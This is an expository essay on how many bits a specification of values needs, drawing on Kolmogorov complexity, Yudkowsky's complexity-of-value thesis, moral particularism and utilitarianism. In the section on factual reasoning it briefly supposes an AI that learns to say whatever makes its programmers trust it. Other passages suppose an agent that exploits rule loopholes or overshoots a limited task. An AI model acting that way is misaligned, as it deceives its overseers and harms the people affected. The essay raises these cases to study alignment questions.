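# How much information a value specification must carry, and whether reflection can generate it

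## What a value specification is and how its information is measured

A value specification is any finite object that determines, for some agent, which actions or outcomes are better than others. A legal code, a computer program, a body of recorded choices or the trained weights of a neural network can serve as one. Anyone who wants to instruct or build such an agent needs to know how much information the specification must contain to determine right action, and whether reflection can supply what it leaves out.

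How much information a value specification must carry and whether reflection can generate it are interdependent questions. If a few sentences are enough, reflection has little to add. If right action depends on thousands of separate considerations that no short principle covers, either someone must specify them all or reasoning must produce them from a smaller starting point, and whether reasoning can do that is disputed. Both questions concern an amount of information, which algorithmic information theory offers a way to measure. This branch of mathematics measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

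### Targets, specifications and facts about the world

The target is the correct ranking of actions or outcomes, which a specification is meant to capture. Some philosophers hold that objective moral facts make the ranking correct, and others that the considered wishes of certain people do. The definitions below apply either way. For example, a hospital's written rules for emergency admissions are a specification, and the order in which patients ought to be admitted is the target. The rules can get that order wrong. Two differently worded sets of rules can also produce the same order, so the length of a rule book is a poor guide to how much information the target contains.

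El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, define a formal specification for software as a program that takes any other program as input and returns whether that program does what it should. The specification's complexity is the length of the shortest program that performs this check. They cite a conjecture that many everyday tasks, such as translation or content recommendation, would need more than a million lines. Their illustration is the European Union's AI Act, which is 144 pages long but is not formal and, according to its critics, not complete. The length of an incomplete document is weak evidence of how long a complete one would be, and the conjecture remains unproven. They also point out that people disagree about which specification is right, for instance in moderating online speech, and measuring complexity cannot resolve that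 disagreement.

A list of right actions mixes information about values with information about the world. Suppose a doctor has 1,000 patients and two drugs, and each patient will recover on one drug and die on the other. The doctor's value can be stated in one sentence, "Give each patient the drug that helps," but the list of right prescriptions has 1,000 entries and may show no pattern. Someone who saw only the list might conclude that the ethics of prescribing is extremely complicated, when nearly all the information in the list is about medicine. Conversely, a colleague who already knows which drug helps each patient needs only the one-sentence instruction, and someone who saw this might wrongly infer that the prescriptions contain hardly any information. Avoiding both mistakes requires a measure that can take some knowledge as given.

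### Description length, conditional and shared

The description length of an object x, written K(x) and better known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and halts. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) credits the idea to Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, who arrived at it independently in the 1960s. Regular objects have a small K. A program that prints the first n binary digits of π has a fixed length apart from the number n, which takes about log n + 2 log log n bits to specify (logarithms are base two, and the second term is for marking where the number ends). A program for the first million digits therefore needs about 30 bits beyond its short fixed part. A sequence of a million coin flips almost certainly needs about a million bits, because hardly any such sequence has a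 program much shorter than the one that contains the whole sequence and prints it.

Most strings are like the coin flips, because there are too few short programs to produce them all. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) restates the classic result that, for any length n, at least a share 1 − 2^(−c) of n-bit strings have a K of n − c or more. With c = 10, fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. So anyone who proposes a short specification is claiming that the target belongs to a small minority of conceivable targets. This is not an objection by itself, because nobody drew the target at random, and the laws of physics belong to a small minority too.

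The measure also applies to functions, which is necessary if a target ranks infinitely many possible cases. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes the function f, so K(target) is the length of the shortest program that captures the target exactly. If the target is uncomputable, no program captures all of it.

Conditional description length, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it receives y for free. If y is x written backwards, K(x|y) is the handful of bits it takes to say "reverse the input", however long x may be. The doctor's case now comes apart cleanly. Let T be the list of right prescriptions, v the values and w the medical facts. Since a fixed program can work out T from v and w,

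K(T) ≤ K(v) + K(w) + constant, and K(T|w) ≤ K(v) + constant.

K(T) can be close to 1,000 bits while K(T|w) is the length of one short rule. The second inequality gives only a lower bound on the information in the doctor's values. If no patient on the list faced a choice between a longer life and less pain, T contains nothing about how to weigh the two, and the doctor's values may be much richer than the prescriptions show.

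Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one object shortens the description of another. Grünwald and Vitányi define the information in y about x as

I(y:x) = K(x) − K(x|y\*),

where y\* is the shortest program for y. (They condition on y\* because it contains a little more than y does, namely the value of K(y) as well, and the equations come out cleaner.) Up to a constant this equals K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), which is the same whichever object comes first. Take two codes of conduct, each with 1,000 verdicts that somebody settled by flipping coins, except that the author of the second copied the first 600 verdicts from the first. Each code costs about 1,000 bits, the pair costs about 1,400, and the mutual information is about 600. Kolmogorov's own illustration was a map, which yields a good deal of information about a region of the earth although the fibres of its paper have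 nothing to do with the soil.

Reflection is any process that revises or extends values by reasoning. The dispute over it concerns a target and a starting point, which consists of the values, dispositions and beliefs from which reflection begins. The mutual information between target and starting point measures how much of the target the starting point already contains. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that computing on one object cannot raise its information about another by more than roughly the length of the program used. One side of the dispute relies on this law.

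### The choice of programming language

K depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Grünwald and Vitányi illustrate this with two general-purpose languages, Java and LISP. A translator from Java to LISP can be written in LISP. Adding it to the front of the shortest Java program for x gives a LISP program for x. So K measured in LISP exceeds K measured in Java by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the translator's length and is the same for every x. A translator from LISP to Java gives the matching bound in the other direction. Because of this result, called the invariance theorem, we can talk about an object's description length without naming a language each time.

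*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) makes the usual comment on the constant, that it may be large but makes no difference for long enough strings. A value specification may not be long enough. *LT^2C^2* (2013), which studies the complexity of short sequences, treats the choice of machine as a fundamental problem for them, because for any given sequence some machine makes its complexity minimal. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to build such a machine by adding one very short instruction to an ordinary language. The instruction makes the machine run some long program that the designer chose beforehand.

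The same recipe can be applied to values. If the long program outputs the entire target and the instruction is a single bit, the target has a description length of one bit in the new language. The target is no simpler than before, because its specification has moved into the interpreter. Similarly, a parent can tell a child simply to be kind only because the child has already learned most of what that involves from years of family life.

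It helps to choose the language before looking at the target, and to include the interpreter's length in the count whenever someone has built it for the purpose. Kolmogorov expected in 1965 that reasonable languages would agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, as *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reports. A difference of a few hundred bits is negligible for a target of a million bits, but for a proposed specification of three sentences it can be as large as the quantity being measured. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, similarly criticizes a popular method for estimating K from small Turing machines. The method's published values lie below about 20 bits, while the theorem behind it holds only up to a constant that he puts at much more than 100.

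In applied work, researchers often choose the language for convenience. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked how many bits one must add to a trained language model (a neural network that predicts text) before it does a given task well. They used a Python interpreter with all its libraries as their machine, so library code did not count toward the total. That is sensible for comparing methods that all use the same libraries, but the totals would be larger if the libraries were counted too.

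### Why a specification gives only an upper bound

No program can compute K for every input. The proof that Vitányi reproduces is related to the paradox about the smallest number that no one can name in a dozen words. Suppose some program did compute K. Then a slightly longer program could take a number m, search through the strings in order, and print the first one whose K is at least m. This second program needs only a fixed part plus about log m bits to specify m. For large m that total is far below m, so the printed string has a description much shorter than m bits, which contradicts its K being at least m.

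One can still approximate K(x) from above by running every program up to the length of x plus a constant, for t steps each, and taking the length of the shortest one that halts with x as output. As t grows, this estimate falls until it reaches K(x). But in general nobody can tell when it has, because a shorter program that is still running might yet halt with x as output. No computable procedure approaches K from below.

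The information in a value specification is easier to bound from above than from below. Exhibiting a program that captures the target proves that K(target) is no greater than that program's length, but not how much shorter another program might be. Lower bounds are harder to prove. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) sets out a theorem of Chaitin's that a true theory cannot prove a string is more complex than the theory itself, up to a constant. Failing for decades to find a short program does not show that the target is long either. A file-compression program, for instance, finds no pattern in the digits of π, though a very short program generates them. In his own work with compressors, Vitányi assumes that natural data contain no such mathematical constructs, in which case a good compressor comes close to K. People disagree about whether moral verdicts resemble natural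 data or the digits of π in this respect.

Even an upper bound on K(x) requires checking that a program's output is x, which is easy when x is a finite string. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that this check is impossible for a function known only through its values, case by case, because one would have to compare the program and the function on infinitely many arguments. A philosopher who tests a moral theory against considered judgements is in much the same position. If the theory has agreed with every judgement so far, its length is an upper bound on the description length of those judgements, but it is an upper bound for the target only if the theory is also right about the cases nobody has tried.

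### Shannon's measure and when it agrees

Claude Shannon's older measure, from 1948, applies to a source of messages, not a single message. If a source emits message x with probability p(x), its entropy is H = Σ p(x) log 1/p(x), and the best possible code uses on average between H and H + 1 bits per message. A source that can emit only two messages has an entropy of at most one bit, even if each message is very long and has no shorter description. One bit is therefore enough to tell a reader which of two moral codes to follow, if the reader already has both. Kolmogorov thought this measure suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but that it was unclear how to apply it to a novel.

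Shannon entropy (H) and average Kolmogorov complexity (K) nearly coincide when the probability distribution is easy to describe. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that for a computable distribution f, the average of K(x) is at least H and at most H + K(f) + a constant. For example, a thousand fair coin flips have an entropy of 1,000 bits, and almost every outcome has a K of about 1,000. The measures can differ widely when the distribution itself is complicated. A source that is certain to emit one particular patternless string has zero entropy, and all the information is in the description of the source. Mutual information also has a Shannon version and a Kolmogorov version, which agree on average under a similar condition. K is the natural measure for the target of a value specification because the target is a single object, usually with no agreed distribution behind it. Shannon entropy is useful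 when someone is uncertain which of several possible targets is right and can assign probabilities to them.

### Approximate specification

K(target) counts only programs that get every verdict right. For many purposes, it is more useful to know the length of the shortest program that is right to a stated degree. Vereshchagin and Vitányi define this for individual strings in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*. Given a string x, a measure of error and a tolerance δ, they study the lowest complexity of any string whose error with respect to x is at most δ. If the error is the share of positions at which two strings differ, the definition applies directly to a table of verdicts.

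The number of bits saved by tolerating errors varies from string to string. In one experiment that Vereshchagin and Vitányi describe, the experimenters added random specks to a simple black-and-white picture of a cross. Reproducing the speckled picture exactly took about 3,100 bits, but about 250 bits were enough to recover the original cross with only three wrong pixels. Both figures could be too high, because the experimenters used an ordinary compressor in place of K. Vereshchagin and Vitányi also prove that for some long strings, raising the permitted share of errors from one sixth to one third saves almost nothing.

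Vergara-Browne and colleagues generalise the definition from one fixed string to a task, which consists of possible inputs, a probability distribution over them, and a scoring function that grades each answer. The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length of the shortest program whose expected score is at least δ. This definition suits value specifications because the distribution lets common situations count for more than rare ones, and the scoring function can penalise some mistakes more than others. They also define a conditional version, in which the program can use a trained model without counting the model's length. They take the difference between the two lengths as the information that the model contains about the task. The model corresponds to the colleague who knows the patients in the doctor's case. In practice they can put upper bounds only on the conditional length.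 Nobody knows how to find a short program that does such tasks without a trained model, so the difference remains unmeasured.

### A world of 1,000 situations

Suppose an agent will only ever meet 1,000 kinds of situation, and each involves one act that is either permitted or forbidden. The target is then a string of 1,000 bits.

If the verdicts are unrelated to one another, the string is like a run of coin flips, and the specification needs about 1,000 bits because it has to list every verdict.

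Suppose instead that a short rule gives the right verdict in all but 30 kinds, and that the exceptions follow no pattern. An exact specification then consists of the rule and a list of exceptions. Naming one kind out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so naming 30 in sequence takes about 300. But the order of the names doesn't matter, and leaving it out saves about 108 bits, the logarithm of the number of possible orders. The list therefore takes about 191 bits, the logarithm of the number of ways to choose 30 kinds from 1,000. The full specification also includes the rule, perhaps ten bits to state that there are 30 exceptions, and a constant for the program that combines the parts. With a rule of 100 bits, the total is about 300 bits, against 1,000 for the bare table. The saving shrinks as the number of exceptions grows, and at 500 exceptions the list alone takes about 995 bits, so the rule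 no longer helps.

The rule alone takes 100 bits and is right in 97% of kinds. It is an approximate specification, a third as long as the exact one.

The same tolerance shortens the specification of the table of unrelated verdicts by a much smaller proportion. Any one candidate table lies within 30 errors of about 2^191 tables. Covering all 2^1,000 possible tables therefore takes at least about 2^809 candidates, so most tables need a specification of roughly 800 bits even at 97% accuracy. (The approximation that Vereshchagin and Vitányi use for the number of neighbouring tables gives 806 bits, up to a term that grows with the logarithm of the table's length.) The saving is about 190 bits, similar to before, and it could not be much greater for any table, because an approximate table plus a list of its 30 errors gives the exact table. Tolerating a few errors therefore makes a specification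 short only if most of the exact specification was taken up by exceptions.

The example doesn't show whether the missing 3% matters. The 30 exceptions might be mistakes by whoever drew up the table, like the specks on the cross, in which case the rule alone is closer to the true target than the full list. They might be kinds of situation that arise once a century. Or they might be cases in which the rule permits something terrible, and an agent that follows the rule with great skill might seek those cases out. The harm from small errors therefore has to be calculated separately.

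## The case that a value specification must be long

The best-known argument that human values need a long specification comes from AI safety research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of that field, calls the claim complexity of value and explains it in Arbital's article *Complexity of value*. Suppose someone builds an AI that must do right without asking for advice or gathering more data about what people want. Everything it needs to know about values must be in it when its builders finish. Yudkowsky claims that its preferences would then have to contain a large amount of information in Kolmogorov's sense, and that an AI pursuing a goal with a short description would not do acceptably well.

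The claim covers direct specifications only. Yudkowsky sets aside what he calls meta solutions, such as an AI that studies people to find out what they want. Such a specification by reference may be short. The claim also goes beyond the orthogonality thesis, the view that an agent of any intelligence can have almost any goal. That thesis allows a brilliant agent that wants only paperclips, but such an agent would be easy to avoid if right action had a five-line definition that programmers could type in.

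Yudkowsky also limits the claim to specifications that someone could acceptably use. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, and he allows that a very simple machine with perhaps 100 states might pick out human values by re-running evolution until a species like ours appeared. He excludes this machine because it would need an absurd amount of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species along the way. So his claim could be true even if K(target) is small, because the shortest usable specification may be far longer than the shortest one.

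### Values that do not reduce to one another

Yudkowsky's first supporting proposition, intrinsic complexity, is that value consists of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. He starts from the moral philosopher William Frankena's eighteen-entry list of things that people in many cultures value for their own sake, including life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, novelty and a good reputation.

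People often pursue one item on the list for the sake of another, so it might seem possible to shorten the list. For example, freedom tends to make people happier, so perhaps we value it only as a means to happiness. Yudkowsky tests such proposals by imagining a powerful agent that cares only about happiness. A weak agent with the same goal might well give people a little more freedom. A powerful one would look for the most effective method, which could be to manufacture a vast number of brains and make each as happy as possible. Anyone who thinks this outcome leaves out something important values more than happiness. The test assumes that such reactions are evidence about the target, and a committed hedonist can answer that the reactions are mistaken.

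Frankena's list is only about 600 characters long, so having eighteen values does not by itself make a specification long. If Yudkowsky is right, most of the length comes from defining the terms, because a program would have to distinguish friendship from a convincing imitation of it, or valuable novelty from noise. English speakers already know roughly what the words mean, so the list has a short description conditional on their knowledge, which may be why it seems nearly complete.

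He illustrates the missing definitions with an imaginary attempt to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more correction, a person living in a simulated world. The programmers explain that people should believe true things and have relationships with real people. The AI then asks what makes a human relationship good. Each of the programmers' answers contains something the AI could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

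Description length makes this idea exact. Grünwald and Vitányi prove an equation for the description length of a pair of objects. Applied repeatedly, it shows that the description length of a series of answers is roughly the sum of the lengths of each answer given all the earlier ones. If a short rule produces the answers, these conditional lengths drop to almost nothing once the series has revealed the rule. If value is intrinsically complex, they stay well above zero for a long time, so the total keeps growing.

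The dialogue can't show which of these is the case. Yudkowsky calls it a very bad example that may still give the right intuition, and he assumes for the sake of argument that the answers do not follow from one another. Even if there is a rule, an AI might fail to predict the next answer because it had not found it. Yudkowsky says that writing the specification by hand would be at least as hard as hand-writing a rule that recognises cats in pictures, which he considers impossible. But engineers get programs that recognise cats by training neural networks on labelled pictures, and the trained weights are a long but finite specification. The comparison therefore suggests that a specification of values would be too long to write by hand, but leaves open whether training could produce one.

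LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, an entry on a discussion site where Yudkowsky's ideas are popular, concedes that simple rules, such as a desire to survive, account for many human choices. The thesis requires only that such rules leave out a large part of what humans value.

A target may also be short and still hard to specify safely. One commenter on Arbital imagines that every human is certain of wanting nothing except as much diamond as possible, and argues that people would still be unwise to commit irrevocably to one particular program for producing it. A reply on the same page is that complexity matters even for limited tasks, because someone who wants an AI to paint all the cars pink must also somehow prevent it from filling galaxies with pink cars. Both points are reasonable, and together they mean that the difficulty of instructing an AI is a poor measure of how many bits the target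 contains.

### The contrast with finding out facts

Yudkowsky contrasts values with factual reasoning, which he thinks has a simple core. An ideal reasoner prefers hypotheses that are simpler and that match the evidence, and these two preferences take little space to write down. In his example, natural selection favoured people who could find fruit trees, recognise poisonous snakes and notice who was plotting against them. Their descendants discovered general relativity, though no ancestor had needed it, because the same core of truth-finding applies to both snakes and physics.

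He argues that nothing similar holds for right and wrong. An AI trained to act well in situations A, B and C may act badly in a very different situation D, because D involves some part of value that the earlier situations did not. If an AI gives correct moral answers that nobody taught it, he thinks it is more likely to have learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it than to have discovered a simple core of ethics.

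Part of this contrast comes from Yudkowsky's setup, in which the AI may not look at humans. A short truth-finding program can arrive at a long and accurate account of the world because observation supplies the information it lacks. The AI in his setup has no similar source of information about human values. The two cases would be much more alike if the AI could study people, or if there were moral facts it could discover in some other way.

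The contrast is also more a statement of the thesis than an argument for it, since someone who believes in a short master principle will say that ethics has a simple core too. Yudkowsky accepts that settling the question requires first settling what makes a moral claim correct. If the correct values are the ones people would hold after bringing their principles and judgements into balance, he sees no reason in advance to expect them to be simple.

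### The counting argument

Yudkowsky's second proposition, the incompressibility of value, is that attempts to reduce values to a simple principle fail and that no simple instruction will happen to produce good outcomes. His examples of failed attempts are Jeremy Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure and computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal to reduce it to improving the compression of sensory information. Bentham's followers would dispute that his attempt failed. Yudkowsky's more general reason is that few strings are compressible. For example, fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes.

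This is true but greatly understated. A 1,000-byte string has 8,000 bits, so saving at least 10 bytes means finding a program of 7,920 bits or less. There are 2^8,000 such strings and fewer than 2^7,921 such programs, so fewer than 1 in 2^79 of the strings, or about one in 600 billion trillion, can be shortened this much. The figure of 1 in 1,024 is the limit for strings that can be shortened by more than ten bits.

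The weakness is in the step from strings to values. The same count applies to strings of 1,000 bytes in general, including those that spell out English prose, and an ordinary compression program shortens a typical passage of prose by a few hundred bytes. The count is correct, but it concerns strings drawn at random, and nobody writes prose by drawing letters at random. Human values also came from somewhere. If they are the residue of thousands of unrelated accidents in evolution and culture, they probably resemble random strings in this respect. If a few general principles explain most of them, they do not. The counting argument gives no help in choosing between these histories. (If 1,000 bytes is already the length of the shortest specification, then of course nothing shorter exists, but that assumes what the argument was supposed to establish.)

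The count does show that a short instruction chosen for its elegance has almost no chance of matching a target that really is complicated. Suppose a table lists 1,000 unrelated verdicts, each decided by a coin flip. Fewer than 2^81 programs are 80 bits or shorter, so the chance that any of them reproduces the table is below 1 in 2^919.

The same figure also supports a short principle that succeeds. If an 80-bit principle agreed with 1,000 considered verdicts, the agreement could not be a coincidence, and the verdicts would have to share a pattern. A proponent of a short specification can therefore win the argument by stating the principle exactly and showing that it gets the cases right, though this is hard to do.

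### Why nobody can prove that values need many bits

Chaitin's theorem rules out proving that a value specification must be long by writing out a long one and showing that no shorter one is equivalent. A formal theory that proves only true statements can't prove this for any specification above a certain length, which depends on the theory.

If a formal theory, which consists of axioms and rules of inference, proves only truths, then there is a number L such that the theory does not prove K(x) > L for any particular string x. A problem set from MIT explains why, using a variant of the argument that no program computes K. Some program P can list all the theory's theorems. A modified version of P could search for a theorem of the form "K(x) > L", print only that x, and halt. This version is only slightly longer than P, so for a large enough L it would be a description of x shorter than L, and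 the theorem would be false.

Baez's *Surprises in Logic* (2016) describes the barrier as surprisingly low. Many objects are more complex than the barrier, but no one can prove this of any specific object. Raatikainen's *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* gives counterexamples to the standard reading, which holds that stronger theories prove higher bounds and that a theory's complexity determines how high. The length of P limits how high the barrier can be, but the barrier's exact height does not measure the theory's strength. For the debate about values, it is enough that every such theory has a barrier.

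The theorem concerns strings written out in full, so a theory can still prove that a string is complex when complexity is part of the string's description. For example, it can easily prove that "the first million-bit string with no shorter description" is complex. A philosopher could similarly deduce that the target is long from the premise that it contains a million unrelated facts, but anyone who doubted the conclusion would also doubt the premise.

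The claim that human values need at least N bits, for a large N, therefore rests on evidence rather than proof. Such evidence can be strong. Nobody doubts that a particular record of a million coin flips needs a long description, even though this can't be proved, because everyone knows how coins behave. We know much less about how values arose. Our evidence is that the items on lists like Frankena's appear to be independent and that short formulas have a poor record. A critic can answer both points by saying that people haven't yet found the right formula.

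### Whether virtue can be written down as rules

Some moral philosophers reached a similar conclusion while studying virtue and moral judgement. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that an adult's moral outlook cannot be codified. If someone wrote theirs down as a set of rules, however subtle, applying the rules mechanically would inevitably strike them as wrong in some cases. He thinks this could happen even if they had not changed their mind, because no universal formula could capture their outlook.

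He bases the claim on an account of what a virtuous person knows. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness. This takes more than being gentle with someone's feelings, because sometimes the important fact is that another person has a right, even though respecting it will upset the first. A kind person has to recognize such cases, so kindness requires a sense of fairness. By the same reasoning, each virtue requires all the others, so one could not write a complete rule for kindness without also covering fairness.

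McDowell also thinks that no ranking of concerns made in advance could settle every choice between them. Suppose that someone misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. A concern for friends, together with the knowledge that this friend is in trouble, explains the act. But on another occasion the same person might rightly give more attention to some other fact.

McDowell uses an example of Ludwig Wittgenstein's to answer the obvious objection that a person who judges consistently must be following some rule, even if the person cannot state it. A pupil told to "add 2" continues correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and so on, convinced that this is the same procedure as before. Any finite stretch of correct behaviour is compatible with a later departure of this kind. McDowell concludes that even in arithmetic, our confidence that people will go on in the same way depends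 on a shared human sense of what counts as the same. He therefore sees no reason to think moral judgement irrational for depending on such a shared sense more openly.

The argument does not settle the target's description length. A person's inability to state a rule is weak evidence that no rule exists. Native speakers can recognize an ungrammatical sentence, often without being able to say why, even though grammar has rules. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that "we can know more than we can tell" and add that machine learning can now encode procedures that people find hard to describe. If a trained network contained a code that no person could write or read, that code would fit most of what McDowell says about written rules and still have a finite length.

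### Particularism

Jonathan Dancy has defended a more radical position, which he explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* as the view that moral thought does not depend on a supply of principles. On this view, principles are at best crutches for people with imperfect moral judgement. His main reason is holism, the view that a consideration that favours an act in one case may be irrelevant or count against it in another. An act's illegality is usually a reason not to do it, but may be a reason to do it in protest if the law intrudes on private life. Dancy compares an experienced moral judge to someone who knows the word "and", which has many uses and, he thinks, no core meaning that covers them all. He calls the result "manageable complexity".

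Holism allows a long specification but does not require one. Suppose that twenty yes-or-no features of a situation can matter morally. If each feature always counted in the same direction and by the same amount, twenty weights would be enough, or 200 bits at ten bits per weight. If the features could interact in any way, the specification might have to be a table with an entry for each of the 2^20 combinations, or about a million bits. Holism rules out fixed weights, but many short rules can let one feature change the significance of another without a full table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives one such rule, which Kant arguably held: a person's happiness counts in favour of an act only when pursuing that happiness is consistent with the moral law.

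Other claims in this literature would affect length more. Richard Holton holds that every moral truth has some principle that explains it, but that no finite set of principles explains them all. Selim Berker argues that particularists must also deny that any finite expression gives the overall verdict from the reasons present in a case. If they are right, and the possible cases are unlimited, no program computes the target, and its description length is infinite. Berker considers this denial a problem for particularism, because he doubts that talk of a consideration "counting in favour" of an act makes sense when no statable function connects such considerations with the verdict.

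Particularists often say that the evaluative is shapeless with respect to the descriptive. On this view, kind acts, for example, have nothing in common that can be stated without words like "kind". Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that two acts cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way, so some function maps full descriptions of acts to moral verdicts. But that function might be an enormous list of separate cases, and philosophers on both sides do not count such a list as a principle. In terms of description length, the dispute is over whether the list can be compressed.

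The encyclopedia distinguishes a weak version of shapelessness from a strong one. According to the weak version, the meaning of "kind" does not include any descriptive pattern. Someone who knew which acts are kind might still discover a pattern among them, much as chemists discovered what samples of water have in common. According to the strong version, there is no pattern to discover. Only the strong version implies that the list is incompressible, and reflecting on the meanings of moral words is not enough to establish that version.

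### What a successful learner shows

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, reply that anyone who can learn to make moral judgements must be following some pattern. They start with how ordinary information changes our verdicts. We judge a broken promise wrong, then right when we learn that breaking it saved a life, then wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result. People learn to respond this way from a limited number of examples, and they can then judge new cases. If right acts shared no descriptive pattern, the examples would give no guidance about those cases.

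This argument can be stated in bits. Anyone with a complete description of a pupil, a record of the pupil's lessons and a list of the pupil's later mistakes could reconstruct the correct verdicts. If we take the descriptions of the situations themselves as given, then

K(verdicts) ≤ K(pupil before the lessons) + K(lessons) + K(mistakes) + constant.

In the earlier world of 1,000 kinds of situation, each with one act that is permitted or forbidden, a teacher goes through the first 100 kinds. The pupil then judges the other 900 and gets 870 right, where guessing would have produced about 450. The lessons take 100 bits, one for each verdict. Identifying the 30 mistaken judgements among the 900 takes about 186 more, plus perhaps ten to say that there were 30. Given the pupil, specifying the whole table therefore takes about 300 bits.

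One explanation is that the verdicts follow a fairly short rule, which the pupil learned. The other is that the table does need 1,000 bits, but the pupil already had about 700 of them before the first lesson, from inborn dispositions and an earlier upbringing. The pupil would do equally well in either case, so the pupil's success cannot show that the specification is short.

McDowell had already given an answer of the second sort. He agreed that pupils need remarkably little teaching, but thought it would be no less remarkable if they had to guess a universal formula from so few examples. In his account, teaching works by altering sensitivities the pupil already has, against a background of common human nature and shared forms of life. A few lessons can therefore be enough, because the pupil did not have to learn most of the specification from the teacher.

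Jackson, Pettit and Smith have a stronger case if the number of situations is unlimited. A full description of a person and everything they had been taught would contain a finite number of bits. If the person could correctly judge many more cases than that number, the verdicts would have to be compressible. Unlimited competence would therefore refute strong shapelessness. But a specification could still be as long as the description of a human being, which is far longer than Yudkowsky's argument requires.

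It is doubtful that anyone's competence extends that far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar dispute. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend moral principles, argue that a person of practical wisdom, who can judge reliably in a full range of novel circumstances, must have at least an implicit grasp of exceptionless principles. Some critics reply that this assumes too much about how far practical wisdom extends, and others prefer to see it as a wide-ranging skill that can fail in utterly novel circumstances. If moral competence has such limits, a good judge provides an approximate specification for familiar situations. A specification that also covers unfamiliar ones could be much longer, and we could not tell how much longer from the judge's record.

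## The case that a value specification can be short

The case for a long specification depends heavily on the failure of short formulas, so the most direct reply would be a short formula that works. Classical utilitarians believe they have one. Another reply is a specification that points to certain people and explains how to consult them, which might be short even if what those people value is complicated. Biology supports the more modest claim that a person's values can contain only a limited amount of information, because each person grows from a finite genome and has a finite amount of experience.

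### One principle and its undefined terms

Classical utilitarians hold that we should do whatever brings about the greatest sum of pleasure minus pain. Written as an instruction, this is about 65 characters long. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) follows Shannon in putting the entropy of English at about one bit per character, so the instruction carries roughly 65 bits for someone who already knows English.

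A program that followed the instruction would need definitions that English speakers don't need. It would have to find the pleasure in a brain, measure its intensity, and determine whether the reward signal in a small learning program is a faint pleasure or none.

It would also need a criterion for what counts as a subject. Whether insects qualify is a familiar problem. A less familiar one is whether two computers running the same simulated mind in sync contain one subject or two, since the answer could double the total.

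Comparing pleasure between people is harder still. Suppose a policy gives Ann three units of pleasure and takes two from Ben. The sum is positive, which counts in favour of the policy. But if Ben's units have meaning only on his own scale, doubling all his numbers describes him equally well, and the sum becomes negative. Adding their units therefore requires a conversion rate for each person. Eight billion rates at ten bits each would take 80 billion bits, although a single rule that derived every rate from some physical property of brains could replace the list.

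A utilitarian has a good answer to much of this. Chemistry gave water a short definition, and pleasure would have one too if it is a single physical or computational property. Which brains have that property would then be a fact about the world, like which drug helps which patient, and the values themselves would be nearly as short as the 65-bit sentence. Even if 1,000 simple properties fitted our use of "pleasure" about equally well, choosing one of them would take only about ten bits.

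Nobody has identified such a property. If none exists, a definition of pleasure might have to list cases, and the short sentence would rely on the listener's knowledge, as the parent's instruction to be kind does. The length of a utilitarian specification therefore depends partly on an unsolved problem about minds.

### Whether simplicity is evidence for a moral theory

When a principle gives a shocking answer in some case, its defenders often keep the principle and dismiss the reaction against it. In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, Zhao asks what could justify this. He adapts an argument about scientific explanation from Elliott Sober and Hans Reichenbach. If two students hand in identical essays, they probably worked together, because students working separately would almost never write the same one.

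Suppose that injuring people, breaking promises and failing to return kindness are all wrong. A pluralist such as the philosopher W. D. Ross explains this by separate duties. If there are n possible duties, there are 2^n possible sets of them, and pluralism by itself gives no reason to expect the set we find. If all wrongness instead comes from one feature, such as causing suffering, there are only m possibilities, one for each candidate feature. The verdicts we find are much more probable if one feature explains them, so by Bayes' rule they favour the single-feature theory unless pluralism was far more plausible to begin with.

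An example illustrates how much disagreement with our judgements this argument could excuse. Suppose there are 20 kinds of act and 1,000 candidate features, and that pluralism and the one-feature view are initially equally plausible. Each possible list of duties then starts with about a millionth of pluralism's probability, and each feature starts with a thousandth of the one-feature view's. If a list and a feature both match all 20 judgements, the feature ends up about 1,000 times more probable than the list, an advantage of ten bits.

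If each judgement has a 10% chance of being mistaken, each one that the list matches and the feature theory contradicts makes the theory nine times less probable relative to the list, which reduces its advantage by 3.2 bits. The theory can contradict three such judgements and still be slightly more probable than the list, but not four. If the chance of a mistake is only 1%, it can contradict only one and remain more probable.

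Zhao thinks this explains why philosophers who agree that there are moral truths still disagree about theory. Moral naturalists, who take ethics to describe part of the natural world, tend to expect simple explanations in ethics, as they do in the rest of nature. Non-naturalists have less reason to expect them. Ross, for example, trusted considered judgements and warned against "a hastily reached simplicity". The argument about science is controversial, and Zhao quotes the philosopher Steven French's view that no argument shows that simplicity is evidence of truth.

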